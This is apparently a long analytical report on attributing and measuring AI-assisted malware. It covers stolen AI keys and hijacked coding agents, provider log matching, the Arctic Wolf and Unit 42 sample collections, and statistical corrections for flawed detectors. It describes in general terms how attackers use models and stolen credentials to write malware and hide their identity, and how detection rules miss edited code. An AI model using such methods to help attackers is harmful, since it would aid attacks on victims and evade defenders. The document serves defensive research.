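Shared code is less specific evidence of who is behind an attack, particularly when criminals sell their software. NyxStealer, which steals passwords, went through six generations on one codebase, but its developers offer it as a service, so the code may identify the product without identifying the customer who used it in an attack.

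Arctic Wolf linked only about 1.4% of its samples, or just over 300, to groups it already tracked. It attributed the great majority to "unknown or lower-skill actors". An unknown actor isn't necessarily a low-skill one, because skilled attackers may also go unidentified.

Mistakes can connect an online identity to other records. Anthropic describes a French-speaking criminal known as frkoo who exposed the address of one of his servers, several Telegram tokens and the login details for a proxy, a server that relays internet traffic. In another case, it found that a group of Chinese-speaking operators was probably in Changsha, in Hunan province, and identified two of them as undergraduates. One member was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Investigators can learn much more from such details than from the language of a code comment.

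### Stolen keys and copied agents

An account can lead investigators to the wrong person if an attacker has stolen access to it. Anthropic says attackers can sell stolen AI keys, use them to run attacks at the owner's expense, and make the activity appear to be the owner's.

GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media, built a scanner to find keys that people had accidentally published in software packages. The hacktivist then rotated requests among these keys, so the requests mixed with the owners' normal traffic. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks while they attacked other organizations, including a French retail chain. Tracing that key to its owner would have identified the victim rather than the attackers.

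Stolen login tokens cause the same problem. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code MCP Attack Enables Persistent Token Theft* notes that after an attacker takes a token, the provider's logs still show a legitimate user and a valid session. A key in a malware sample may likewise belong to a stranger who leaked it.

Resellers also make it harder to identify the person behind an account. A fraudulent reseller may send many customers' requests through one stolen key, then move them all to another when the first stops working. One account can therefore contain the work of many people, but only part of what each of them did.

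Logs on an attacker's machine carry the same uncertainty when the attacker has copied someone else's coding agent. The attacker that OALABS studied had copied a developer's Claude Code installation, and Help Net Security reports that his working directory also held other stolen copies in compressed archives. He apparently took over other people's agents regularly, so even a résumé with a full name could identify the wrong person if it came from a session before the theft.

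### When different attackers use the same model

Programmers' habits leave patterns in code that investigators can use to link one piece of malware to another. If a model writes the code, many of those patterns come from the model. Arctic Wolf points out that a state-sponsored group and an ordinary criminal who use the same tool will leave similar patterns.

Tihanyi and colleagues measured how similarly programs moved data between their parts. Programs from the same model had an average similarity of 0.40, compared with 0.19 for programs from different models. This difference helps a classifier recognize a model, but it also means that two strangers who use the same model may produce similar code, which an analyst could mistake for the work of one author.

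Code quality has also become a less reliable guide to the attacker. Before language models, a campaign that combined custom malware, new exploits and attacks on many victims usually suggested a well-funded team. Anthropic says that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Its cases include a hacktivist with stolen keys, individual criminals and a state espionage operator. All of them attacked multiple victims in campaigns that would until recently have required many skilled people.

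Those cases show that an individual can look like a large team. They don't show how often this happens, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and judging from the Talos logs, skill still seems to affect what attackers achieve. But VoidLink is a good example of the problem, because Check Point credited it to highly skilled developers until finding the planning documents.

Investigators can still consider what an attacker wants, because a model can write better code for a criminal without giving the criminal a reason to spend months stealing diplomats' email. Anthropic relied partly on the choice of targets when it attributed GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation.

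### What a provider can match

A provider can compare evidence that outside analysts never see together. If it has kept a model's replies, it can search them for code from a malware sample. It can also connect a key to an account, and compare the prompts, network addresses and working hours of different accounts.

This can reveal an attacker even after they change keys. Anthropic saw GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, steal keys from an AI vendor and automatically switch to them. The attacker then kept targeting the vendor and other organizations. An outsider with only the keys would have seen two unrelated customers, but Anthropic could see the same work move from one to the other.

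A long, unusual passage that appears in both the malware and a stored reply is strong evidence that the model wrote that part of the file. A few matching common lines are weaker evidence, because they could appear in thousands of replies. If the provider finds no match, the attacker may have edited the code or used another company's model.

Outsiders can check only some of a provider's conclusions. Anthropic publishes aliases, domain names and server addresses, which defenders can compare with their own records. This comparison may confirm that an attacker used a particular server, but not that Claude wrote the malware.

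Outsiders would need the sample's hash, the matching reply, and a record of which model produced the reply and when to check which model produced the code. To check who was behind it, they would need to know how the provider connected the account to its user and ruled out a stolen key. Much of this is private, but a provider could show it to an independent examiner under a confidentiality agreement. The examiner could also run the matching system on files known to come from elsewhere to measure how often it reports a false match.

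## How large collections of AI-linked malware were built and counted

Two collections published in 2026 seem to support conflicting conclusions about how much AI malware there is. Arctic Wolf concluded from its 22,331 files that attackers now routinely develop malware with AI. Unit 42 found only 12 of its 405 samples on customers' computers and concluded that real attacks are a fraction of what public repositories suggest.

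| | Arctic Wolf | Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of files | Several malware repositories | VirusTotal, published research, and WildFire, the company's own file-analysis service |
| Rule for inclusion | A match with an AI-focused YARA rule | AI in the malware, its delivery or its branding |
| Period | February 2025 to February 2026 | Customers' computers: December 2024 to June 2025. WildFire records: June 2024 to June 2025 |
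| Unit counted | Distinct files | Distinct files, then how many of them turned up at customers |
| Headline | Over 22,000 files, so AI use is routine | 12 of 405 reached customers, so most AI malware is experimental |

Arctic Wolf searched for malware with signs of AI and counted the files it found. Unit 42 took files already linked to AI in some way and checked how many had reached its customers. Neither company started with a representative set of malware and measured how much of it involved AI.

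### What Arctic Wolf's rules matched

Arctic Wolf lists ten rules and the share of matches that each produced:

| What the rule looks for | Share of matches |
|---|---|
| Emoji in batch files and other scripts | 30% |
| Model-written Python packed into a standalone program | 18% |
| Emoji in executable code of any kind | 9% |
| Calls to a model at runtime | 8% |
| Embedded keys for AI providers | 7% |
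| Disclaimers and other remarks left by a model | 5% |
| Batch files with more comments than code | 5% |
| Remote-access tools for Microsoft's .NET platform, with signs of a model | 4% |
| Malware for cloud and Linux systems, with signs of a model | 3% |
| PowerShell scripts in the style of WormGPT | 1% |

The shares add up to 90%, and Arctic Wolf doesn't explain the other 10% or say how it counted files that matched two rules. If the shares apply to files, the two emoji rules account for about 8,700 of them, or 39% of the collection. Emoji are among the weakest signs that a model wrote something. The rule for leftover disclaimers and remarks, which can be much better evidence, accounts for only about 1,100 files. Stricter rules could have produced a far smaller count from the same repositories.

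The 7% with embedded keys would be about 1,600 files. In the SentinelLABS search, almost all the files with such keys were harmless. Arctic Wolf's rule may have had extra conditions to exclude ordinary apps, but the published table gives only each rule's name and a short description.

Counts of malware that calls a model at runtime vary just as widely. Arctic Wolf's 8% would be about 1,800 files. Rubrik Zero Labs' *The Evolving Threat Landscape* reports more than 1,000 malicious programs on VirusTotal that connect to model providers, but adds that some use the model only as a lure. Fetterman, who looked for evidence of operational use, knew of roughly nine named families and about 20 further examples. These numbers are compatible because a family can contain many files, but anyone quoting one should say what was counted.

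Even a very accurate rule can produce thousands of false matches in a large repository. VirusTotal's *Retrohunt* describes a tool that runs YARA rules over more than 500 million files from the past year. If half of those files were harmless and a rule wrongly matched one harmless file in 10,000, it would produce 25,000 false matches, more than Arctic Wolf's entire collection.

Researchers can check for this problem before they search by testing a rule against VirusTotal's collection of about a million known harmless files, which usually takes less than a minute. The imaginary rule would match about 100 of them. Arctic Wolf doesn't report such a test.

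Arctic Wolf chose the 92 scripts it examined by hand for their variety, new behavior and distinctive markers, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for the other 22,239 files. A random sample of the same size could have given a rough estimate. For example, if 74 of 92 random files had been AI-written malware, Arctic Wolf could have estimated the share in the whole collection at 80%, give or take about 8 percentage points.

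Arctic Wolf's list of 14 malware clusters also shows how mixed the collection is. One cluster is the kind of tool that companies use to test whether security software on their own systems raises an alarm. Another consists of files that can't run, for example because they try to load a Windows hacking program as if it were a Python library. For a third, a loader called Somalifuscator, AI's role is listed only as "third-party obfuscation tooling", which doesn't describe a use of AI.

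Arctic Wolf linked 1.4% of the files to known groups or targeted attacks, and these files have the best independent evidence of a real attacker. Any harmless files among the rest would have no attacker behind them.

### Files that no antivirus product flagged

When Arctic Wolf collected the files, 39% had no detections from signature-based antivirus products, and 16% had at least 40. Arctic Wolf takes the undetected files as evidence that much of this malware is "structurally new", since signature-based products look for known code.

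But scanners also detect nothing in harmless files. In *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal*, 53% of new files had no detections on their first scan, so a 39% share with no detections isn't surprising for a collection that includes many harmless files. The comparison is rough, because two-thirds of the files in that study were Windows programs, while Arctic Wolf's rules matched many scripts.

One way to tell new malware from harmless files is to wait, because antivirus companies keep adding signatures and may later recognize malware they missed at first. The VirusTotal study found that 600,000 files, or only 0.3% of new files, went from no detections to at least four, half of them within a week. That is a minimum, because the researchers had a single report for 82% of the files, so they couldn't see whether those results changed. Arctic Wolf gives detections only at the time of collection and doesn't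 say how long the files had been public by then. An undetected file is more likely to be harmless if scanners have checked it repeatedly for a year than if it was uploaded that morning.

Another way is to look at related files. The VirusTotal researchers grouped files with similar structures and found 190,000 undetected files in groups where scanners had flagged most members. Those are probably malware that the scanners missed. Arctic Wolf also grouped its samples by similarity, so it could have reported how many undetected files were in groups of known malware.

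Arctic Wolf ran some samples in a laboratory, where its own security product blocked most of them before they started. This is evidence that the collection contains real malware, but the company doesn't say how many samples it ran or how many of them other products had missed. The 39% probably includes both new malware and harmless files, in unknown proportions.

### Did DeepSeek R1 cause a surge?

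Arctic Wolf published monthly submission counts and described the increase after the release of DeepSeek R1 as "a dramatic step-change in malware output".

| Month | Submissions | Month | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 155 | September 2025 | 1,751 |
| March 2025 | 1,441 | October 2025 | 1,453 |
| April 2025 | 1,632 | November 2025 | 1,823 |
| May 2025 | 1,881 | December 2025 | 2,150 |
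| June 2025 | 1,793 | January 2026 | 2,049 |
| July 2025 | 2,003 | February 2026 | 1,321 |
| August 2025 | 2,454 | Total | 21,906 |

The total is 425 short of the full collection, a gap Arctic Wolf attributes to missing metadata. The lack of figures from before R1 is a more serious problem, because the table would look the same even if the same rules had matched 1,500 files a month throughout 2024.

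The figure for February 2025 may be low because it covers only the last few days of the month, rather than because a surge began in March. Arctic Wolf describes its period as a rolling window and doesn't give the first and last days. At March's rate of about 46 files a day, February's 155 files would take a little over three days to accumulate. The first and last months together have 1,476 files, about as many as March alone, as we would expect if Arctic Wolf had searched exactly one year of files, from near the end of February 2025 to near the end of February 2026.

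VirusTotal's tool lets premium customers search back 12 months. If Arctic Wolf used it, a search in February 2026 couldn't have reached any files from before R1, which would also explain why there is no baseline. This is a guess, but Arctic Wolf could settle it by publishing the dates.

After March, the numbers rise by 70% to a peak in August, then fall almost to the March level by October. A steady spread of AI among malware authors would probably have produced a smoother trend. Some of the variation may come from changes in how many files people uploaded, and some from harmless programmers, who were also using more AI. Other companies also released models during the year.

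To test the claim about R1, researchers would need to run the same rules on files from 2024 and divide each month's matches by the number of similar files uploaded that month. They could then compare files that carry DeepSeek's citation tags with the rest. A sudden rise in tagged files after January 2025 would show that people had started using DeepSeek, but not that they produced more malware, since they might have used it to write scripts they would otherwise have written by hand or with ChatGPT.

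### The 12 samples on customers' machines

Unit 42 looked for its 405 samples in telemetry from Cortex XDR, a product that monitors customers' computers. It excluded accounts used for testing. The 12 samples it found belong to five families, whose connections with AI are very different:

| Family | Samples | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | Researchers think a model wrote part of the code |
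| Recipe Lister, a recipe app with a hidden backdoor | 1 | Unit 42 classifies it as a fake AI application |
| Oyster backdoor, disguised as a Dropbox installer | 1 | Unit 42 says attackers generate delivery code with AI |
| Rhadamanthys, a data stealer | 1 | Part of an infection chain that used AI |
| A file that imitates the antivirus product 360 Total Security | 1 | Arrived alongside AI-branded lures |

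The text of Unit 42's report mentions seven FunkSec variants, but its list of hashes has eight, which is the number needed to reach the total of 12 samples on customers' machines. FunkSec makes up about two-thirds of those samples with either count. All of its variants share a codebase, and counting families instead of files would reduce the total from 12 to five.

Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the 12 families as calling a model at runtime, and FunkSec is the only one for which it reports model-written code in the malware itself. For Rhadamanthys, Unit 42 relies on earlier reporting by the security company Symantec. Symantec's *Growing Number of Threats Leveraging AI*, from July 2024, describes phishing emails containing code that a model had apparently written. The code downloaded well-known malware, including Rhadamanthys and Oyster. In this kind of attack, a model may have written the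 script that delivers the malware while people wrote the malware. A count of AI-assisted attacks should include this attack, but a count of AI-written malware should probably include only the script.

In the published evidence, Recipe Lister has the weakest connection to AI. Trend Micro's *EvilAI Operators Use AI-Generated Code and Fake Apps for Far-Reaching Attacks* places it in a campaign of working apps with malware hidden inside. Some of the apps pose as AI tools, but Recipe Lister is a recipe manager. Trend Micro says the attackers used AI models to write code that would look legitimate to scanners, but its example is a different app, JustAskJacky.

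Yet Recipe Lister was by far the most common of the 12, reaching more than 50 organizations and setting off over 9,600 alerts. If Unit 42 had counted affected organizations instead of files, this one app could have dominated the results, and the main finding might have been about fake software.

The unit being counted can be unclear even within one report. For the first week of monitoring the campaign, Trend Micro reported 29 cases in Asia, the Middle East and Africa combined, but 74 in India alone. These figures come from two tables that apparently count different things, perhaps organizations in one and devices in the other.

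### What 12 out of 405 means

A success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, so 12 out of 405 isn't one. Many of the 405 files were demonstrations that nobody sent to a victim, and Unit 42 says its products blocked all 12 of the others it counted. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) still treats the result as a measure of how well AI malware works, and Unit 42 itself concludes that malware authors haven't managed to use AI to get past defenses.

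The 3% figure (12 out of 405) also doesn't measure the share of attacks that used AI. To find that share, Unit 42 would have to start with all the attacks on its customers and determine how many involved AI. Suppose its customers encountered 1,000 malicious files in the period. If the 12 were the only ones connected with AI, the share would be 1.2%. If models had also helped write 600 of the others without leaving a recognizable trace, the share would be 61%, but Unit 42 would still have reported 12 out of 405.

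The 3% suggests that few AI-linked samples reach real computers, but this may be true of malware in general. Unit 42 gives no figure for ordinary samples. The nearest comparison is in *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal*, which looked up a year of VirusTotal files in another antivirus company's telemetry. Only 1.2% of the files flagged by at least four scanners appeared there, compared with 1.8% of those flagged by at least one.

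By that standard, 3% isn't low. We can't conclude that AI-linked malware is more likely to reach victims, because the data come from different companies and years. Unit 42 also took some of its samples from WildFire, which receives files from the company's own customers, and that alone would raise the overlap. We also can't attribute the absence of the other 97% to AI without a comparable figure for malware that doesn't involve AI.

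Malware that reaches customers is also often missing from repositories. The VirusTotal study randomly sampled a million files that the antivirus company had detected as malicious but that were absent from the study's year of VirusTotal data. Of these, 89.1% had never been submitted to VirusTotal. If AI-assisted malware is similar, many of the files attackers used could not have entered either collection.

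Unit 42 looked for the samples only among its own customers, so its data can't show that about 97% of them exist only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal, as it claims. Its network records also contain between 15 and 20 of the 405 samples, so at least three that were not found on customers' computers had still reached WildFire through a firewall or a monitoring program. Some of these may have been tests, because Unit 42 mentions excluding test accounts only from the computer data.

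Another limitation is that Unit 42's data from customers' computers end in June 2025, though it published its report on August 25, 2026. A sample created after June 2025 could be among the 405 but not among the 12. For instance, Unit 42 mentions AI ransomware whose ransom address belongs to the first block of Bitcoin transactions. This sounds like PromptLock, whose prompt contains an address that ESET (2025) says is reportedly linked to Bitcoin's creator. PromptLock reached VirusTotal in August 2025, two months after the data from customers' computers end.

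Unit 42 doesn't say how many of its samples are that recent. Most of the coding-agent cases described earlier also date from after June 2025, so a report with "August 2026" in its title mainly covers customers' experience in the first half of 2025.

### How research, tests and repeats enter repositories

Unit 42 sorts the samples that its customers never encountered into three groups: research code, security tests and malware that uses AI only as branding. It says research code is the largest group but gives no numbers for any of them.

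Researchers upload their own programs to see whether scanners detect them, or to share them. Unit 42 recognized many by their settings, which pointed to the developer's own computer or a private network. Others contained detailed debugging messages or had been uploaded only once, by a university or security company. One project can produce several samples. ESET (2025) lists seven hashes for PromptLock, so one academic prototype could make up almost 2% of a collection of 405 samples. Recorded Future found that many announcements of the "first-ever" AI malware concerned narrow research demonstrations or proofs of concept.

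Some of Unit 42's signs are better evidence than others. A ransom address that no one can collect money from is hard to reconcile with a real extortion attempt. Debugging messages are less convincing, since careless criminals leave them in too, especially when a model writes the code. Unit 42 also treats folder names containing "research", "mal" or "analysis" as a sign of research. But analysts keep real malware in folders like that, so the name may show only that an analyst had the file.

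Security teams add files to these collections when they test their defenses. After a company publishes a report on new AI malware, others may run the same samples through their own systems to check that the malware would be caught. Commercial services automate this by simulating attacks. According to Unit 42, the same organization typically uploads one file several times within a short period, often during office hours. The file may be genuine malware, but these uploads are a response to publicity.

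Counting hashes removes exact repeats, which makes a substantial difference. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* covered a year of data containing 328 million reports on 235 million files, about 1.4 per file. Both companies counted distinct files, so repeated uploads of the same file shouldn't have inflated their totals. Arctic Wolf's monthly table uses the word "submissions", but its total is slightly below the number of distinct files, so it probably counts each file once.

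Counting files by hash overcounts malware when developers upload successive versions to test them against scanners, as PROMPTFLUX's developer apparently did, because each version has a different hash. Malware that alters itself as it spreads can add millions of samples. The largest family in the VirusTotal study, Berbew, had 19.4 million samples but appeared on fewer than 2,000 devices in the antivirus company's telemetry, while 198 samples of an unwanted program called Dotsetupio appeared on 1.1 million devices. A language model can also produce new versions of a script with little effort, so the number of AI-written files could grow quickly without more attackers.

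Grouping related files gives a more useful count. CAIRN, the Talos toolkit that Fetterman describes, can connect files that have the same submitter, contact the same domain, or import the same Windows functions. An analyst could use these links to see, for example, that 40 samples came from one developer's afternoon of testing. Some of CAIRN's filters also require more than one sign. The filter for AI agents looks for files that contain both the format models use to call tools and words for offensive capabilities. A file with both might still be a legitimate security tool, so someone has to examine it.

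Files that only use AI branding are easier to handle, provided researchers count them separately. They are often real threats to the people who download them, but they are not evidence that attackers use AI.

None of Unit 42's three groups covers malware that attackers used against other companies' customers. LameHug, which reached Ukrainian targets in phishing emails, wouldn't fit into any of them. A sample missing from one company's telemetry may still have been used in a real attack, so its absence isn't enough to classify it as research or testing.

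### What each collection supports

Arctic Wolf's collection is good evidence that people use language models to write malware of many types and in several languages. The best evidence comes from individual cases, such as NyxStealer, a password stealer that its developers offer as a service. A few such cases are enough to show that AI-assisted malware exists outside research demonstrations. The true number of AI-assisted malware files could be higher or lower than 22,331, the number of files that matched the rules, because some of those files may be harmless or written by people, and the rules would miss malware whose author had removed the signs.

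In the first half of 2025, Unit 42's customers encountered few of the AI-linked samples that it knew about, and existing products caught those that arrived. This could reasonably reassure a security team deciding whether to buy a special defense against AI malware. But the study is weak evidence of how often attackers used AI, since a well-edited script with no trace of a model would probably not have been among the 405 samples.

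The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Attackers could routinely use AI to write scripts while the samples that researchers label as AI malware rarely appear on customers' computers. Unit 42 could look up Arctic Wolf's 22,331 hashes in its telemetry from the same months, along with an equal number of ordinary files of the same types, ages and detection counts. If the AI-linked files turned up much less often than the others, that would be stronger evidence that most of them were experiments.

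## Estimating how common AI-assisted malware is

The share of malware that attackers make with AI depends on whether researchers count files, families of related programs, campaigns or successful break-ins. All four are reasonable, but they can give very different percentages because some attackers produce far more files than others.

### One campaign, 443 files

In January 2026, the security company McAfee found 443 malicious zip archives that posed as game cheats, drivers, AI image generators and other free downloads. Tyagi (2026), in *AI Wrote This Malware*, traces what happened when a victim opened one. A harmless program in the archive loaded a malicious component, which fetched a script from the attackers' server. The script then installed software that used the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency. The size of the operation depends on what we count:

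| Unit | Number |
|---|---|
| Campaigns | 1 |
| Chains of infection, each with its own control servers and scripts | 17 |
| Versions of the malicious component | 48 |
| Zip archives | 443 |
| Names under which the archives circulated | Over 1,700 |

The evidence of AI is in the scripts, several of which have comments explaining each step. One comment describes downloading a program "from your GitHub URL", which sounds like a chatbot addressing its user. Tyagi reports no such signs in the archives, and the server sent the script only when PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool, requested it. A researcher who searched a repository for archives with signs of AI could therefore miss the whole campaign, but one who knew about the scripts might add 443 files to the total.

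Suppose nine other operations that month used 50 archives each and no AI. The McAfee campaign would then be 10% of the operations but 50% of the archives (443 of 893). Language models can widen the gap between these two shares. In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 200 working versions of one data-stealing program, at an average cost of $0.41 to $0.73 each. In a repository, these would count as 200 samples even though they came from a single experiment.

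Counting operations is the best way to find out how many attackers use AI. An antivirus company planning its workload would care more about the number of files, and a government concerned about harm would start by counting successful break-ins. Counting malware families is less useful, because hundreds of customers may use the same commercial malware, some with AI and some without. Researchers also have to choose a period. For example, McAfee has detected versions of one piece of malware since December 2024, but its AI-written parts seem to be a recent addition.

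Some published percentages don't have a clearly defined population. Ahi and Valizadeh (2026), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Generative AI in Cybersecurity and Privacy*, report that the share of malware detections involving language models rose from 2% in 2021 to a projected 50% in 2025. They credit the data to the research company Cybersecurity Ventures but don't explain how anyone identified the AI-assisted cases, so the percentages can't be treated as measurements. The 2021 figure amounts to 1.7 million detections in the year before ChatGPT appeared, when few people had access to a model that could write useful code. Their abstract also describes the malware as "LLM-generated", a much stronger claim than the "LLM-assisted" in their table.

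### Correcting for false alarms and misses

Once researchers have chosen a population, they need a test for AI use, such as a YARA rule, a classifier or an analyst's judgment. The test's sensitivity is the share of AI-assisted files it flags. Its specificity is the share of other files it leaves unflagged, so a test with 97% specificity wrongly flags 3% of files written without AI.

Because of these errors, the share of files that a test flags can differ greatly from the share that involved AI. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive results is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave a correction:

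true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the formula in a few lines. The flagged files are a mixture of correct results and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving this equation for prevalence gives the correction.

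Suppose a test with 40% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 100 of 1,000 malicious scripts. The formula gives 0.07 / 0.37, or about 19%. As a check, if attackers used AI for 189 of the scripts, the test would catch about 76 of them and wrongly flag about 24 of the other 811, for a total of 100.

If the specificity were 90%, however, the estimate would be zero. A test that wrongly flags 10% of human-written scripts would flag 100 out of 1,000 even if no attacker had used AI. The table shows the estimated prevalence for other error rates, always with 10% of the scripts flagged:

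| Sensitivity | Specificity 99% | Specificity 97% | Specificity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47% | 41% | 0% |
| 40% | 23% | 19% | 0% |
| 80% | 11% | 9% | 0% |

All nine estimates come from the same 100 flagged scripts. With a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 85%, the formula would give −20%, which is impossible. Edwards and colleagues explain that such a result means the assumed error rates don't fit the data, so researchers can at least rule those rates out.

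The correction fails if a detector flags AI-assisted and human-written files equally often, because the denominator is then zero. This could easily happen with malware, since none of the trained detectors in AICD Bench beat random guessing in the basic test.

### Why the error rates are unknown

Nobody knows the sensitivity or specificity of these tests on real malware, because nobody has a large, representative set of malicious files whose authorship is certain. Analysts also tend to examine only the files that a test has flagged. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* discusses the same problem in medicine, where doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only in patients with a positive result.

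In the earlier example, analysts who checked the 100 flagged scripts might find that 76 involved AI. They could then say that attackers had used AI for at least 7.6% of the 1,000 scripts. But they would miss the 113 AI-assisted scripts among the 900 that the test didn't flag. To estimate the test's sensitivity, they would also have to check some of those 900.

Specificity is easier to estimate, because hardly any malware from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 involved a language model. A test that flags an older file is almost certainly wrong. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) applies this idea to email. The email security company and its academic partners ran AI detectors on malicious messages from before ChatGPT to see how often the detectors wrongly flagged human writing, then ran them on later messages.

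Old malware can also produce many false alarms. Li and colleagues (2026), in *MASCOT-Android*, collected the source code of 1,093 Android malware projects on GitHub, dating from 2011 to January 2025, and ran two AI detectors on the Java projects. The number labeled as AI-assisted began to rise between 2017 and 2018, which the researchers note broadly matches the arrival of early language models such as GPT-1. Those models couldn't write a working app, so the labels must be wrong. The researchers acknowledge false alarms before 2018, and the same reasoning applies to nearly all the projects from the next few years. They don't give the share of projects flagged in each year, which could have been used to estimate specificity.

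The two detectors' results can also conflict. For one file from 2024, GPTSniffer gave a 99.9% probability that a model had written it, while GPTZero classified it as mainly human-written. Li and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about any single project from these results.

Error rates from one set of files may not apply to another. The same researchers trained a classifier to recognize malware projects from their README files, the descriptions that programmers publish with their code. In tests on prepared data, it wrongly flagged 1.06% of the harmless descriptions. On a week of GitHub projects, 9 of the 83 that it labeled as Android malware were harmless. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second is a share of the flagged projects and not of the harmless ones, but the researchers found more mistakes than they had expected. Some of the descriptions were in Korean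 or Portuguese. Others contained only a few words, and the researchers had removed such short descriptions from the prepared data.

A small test set adds further uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. About four-fifths of the variance (the square of the standard error) comes from uncertainty in the specificity, which the researchers estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

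### Malware made in the laboratory

Researchers could estimate a test's sensitivity by having models write malware and counting how many of the files the test flags. In *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026) built a dataset that might help. It pairs 817 malicious PowerShell scripts and 1,127 one-line commands with descriptions of what they do. The team trained four small open models on most of these pairs, then had them write code from the descriptions in 236 other pairs.

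The researchers ran the generated code and the originals in a sandbox and recorded which detection rules each triggered. Code from the best model, made by DeepSeek, triggered exactly the same rules as the original in 48.4% of cases. The median overlap was 84.5%, where overlap is the number of rules that both versions triggered divided by the number that at least one triggered.

Pianese and colleagues studied whether small models could produce working malware, but one of their results also bears on whether AI-written malware can be recognized. A Microsoft tool that checks PowerShell code for bad practices found none in 44.0% of the DeepSeek model's output and 38.9% of the real malware. If those rates held elsewhere and people had written all the real malware, a clean result would be only about 1.1 times as likely for an AI-written script as for a human-written one, so it would hardly help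 an analyst tell them apart.

The generated scripts may not resemble what attackers get from a chatbot. The models had learned from real malware, so they probably imitate its style more closely than a general-purpose model would. They were also given step-by-step descriptions of existing malware, whereas an attacker might type a vague request and then paste in error messages. The researchers left out scripts longer than about 250 lines and undid the obfuscation that many attackers add. The real scripts can't be assumed to be human-written either, because attackers may have used AI for some of them.

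Another problem is that a model can vary the structure of its programs when told to. Each of the 200 programs from Hortea and colleagues had one part to find files, one to encrypt them, one to send them to a server and one to coordinate the rest. Claude wrote 100 programs from a plain description of the task. For the other 100, it received a record of its earlier versions and instructions to do something different. On a scale where 0 means identical structure, the average difference between two coordinating scripts was 0.085 with the plain description and 0.38 when Claude had to vary them.

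Despite this variety, a single text pattern was enough to match every coordinating script in either set of 100, and no part of the program needed more than three patterns, because the researchers had fixed the names of the files and functions that connected the parts. A YARA rule based on those names would have a sensitivity of 100% in this experiment but might not match any real malware. The 200 files therefore provide little more information about sensitivity than a single file would.

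To build a better test set, many people of varying skill would use many models to make many kinds of malware, then edit the results as attackers do. Recovered session logs could add real examples, but they come mostly from careless attackers, whose code tends to be easier to detect, so the test's sensitivity would look higher than it is.

### Ordinary software and spam

No one has measured how much malware is AI-assisted, but other kinds of code and text offer a rough comparison. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written functions in Python code on GitHub. They estimated that by December 2024 AI wrote about 30% of the functions from contributors in the United States, compared with 15% in Russia and 12% in China. These estimates depend on the classifier's error rates, and the shares have probably risen since coding agents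 became popular in 2025.

Malware authors are programmers, so they are unlikely to largely avoid tools that so many other programmers use. But commercial models refuse some of their requests, and attackers reuse a lot of old code. The figures for ordinary software make a very low share of AI-assisted malware less plausible, but they don't measure that share.

Spam is a closer comparison in one respect, because spammers also want to evade security products. The study with Barracuda estimated that by April 2025 AI had generated at least 51% of the spam in its data and at least 14% of the business email compromise messages, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain money. If AI use differs this much between two kinds of malicious email, it could differ just as much between phishing scripts and ransomware. Some of the spam also seemed to be reworded versions of the same message,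 so the share of spammers using AI may differ from 51%.

### Why counts rise and fall

The number of known cases can rise because attackers use AI more, because researchers search harder, as Fetterman did with CAIRN, or because attackers become less careful. For example, if more beginners start using AI and leave chatbot comments in their scripts, the number of recognizable cases may grow faster than the number of attackers who use AI.

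A falling count can mean that attackers have become better at hiding their use of AI. Suppose they double that use from 20% to 40% of scripts, while more careful editing halves a test's sensitivity from 40% to 20%. If the test's specificity stays at 97%, the share of scripts it flags falls from 10.4% to 9.8%, and an analyst who looked only at that share would report a slight decline in AI use.

To track a trend, researchers would have to keep the same search method and effort and remeasure the error rates each year. Specificity will become harder to measure because malware from before ChatGPT resembles current malware less and less, and researchers can no longer assume that a new file was made without AI.

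### Estimating the total from two lists

Ecologists have a method for counting animals that they can't see all at once. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. This method, capture–recapture, also works with two overlapping lists of cases:

estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both

Suppose one security company knows of 60 AI-assisted campaigns and another knows of 40, with 12 on both lists. The first company has found 12 of the second company's 40 campaigns, or 30%. If it has also found 30% of all the campaigns, the total is 60 / 0.3, or 200.

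This estimate assumes that the lists are independent, meaning a campaign on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Security companies often break this assumption by sharing samples and reading one another's reports. If the first company told the second about 18 campaigns the second had missed, the second list would grow to 58 and the overlap to 30. The estimate would fall from 200 to 116, even though the actual number of campaigns had not changed.

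Companies with different customers can cause the opposite error. If one works mainly in Japan and the other in Brazil, they might have only three campaigns in common, and the estimate would be 800.

The Arctic Wolf and Unit 42 collections would be unsuitable for this method even if every file in them were AI-assisted malware, because both drew on public repositories and the same discovery could easily end up in each.

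A third list would help researchers detect some of these dependencies, but it wouldn't solve concealment. Campaigns with obvious signs of AI are likely to be on every list, which makes the overlap large and the estimated total too small. A campaign whose attackers removed every sign can't be on any list, so the method can't count it. Capture–recapture also estimates only the number of AI-assisted campaigns, so researchers would still need the total number of campaigns to calculate prevalence.

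### A feasible study

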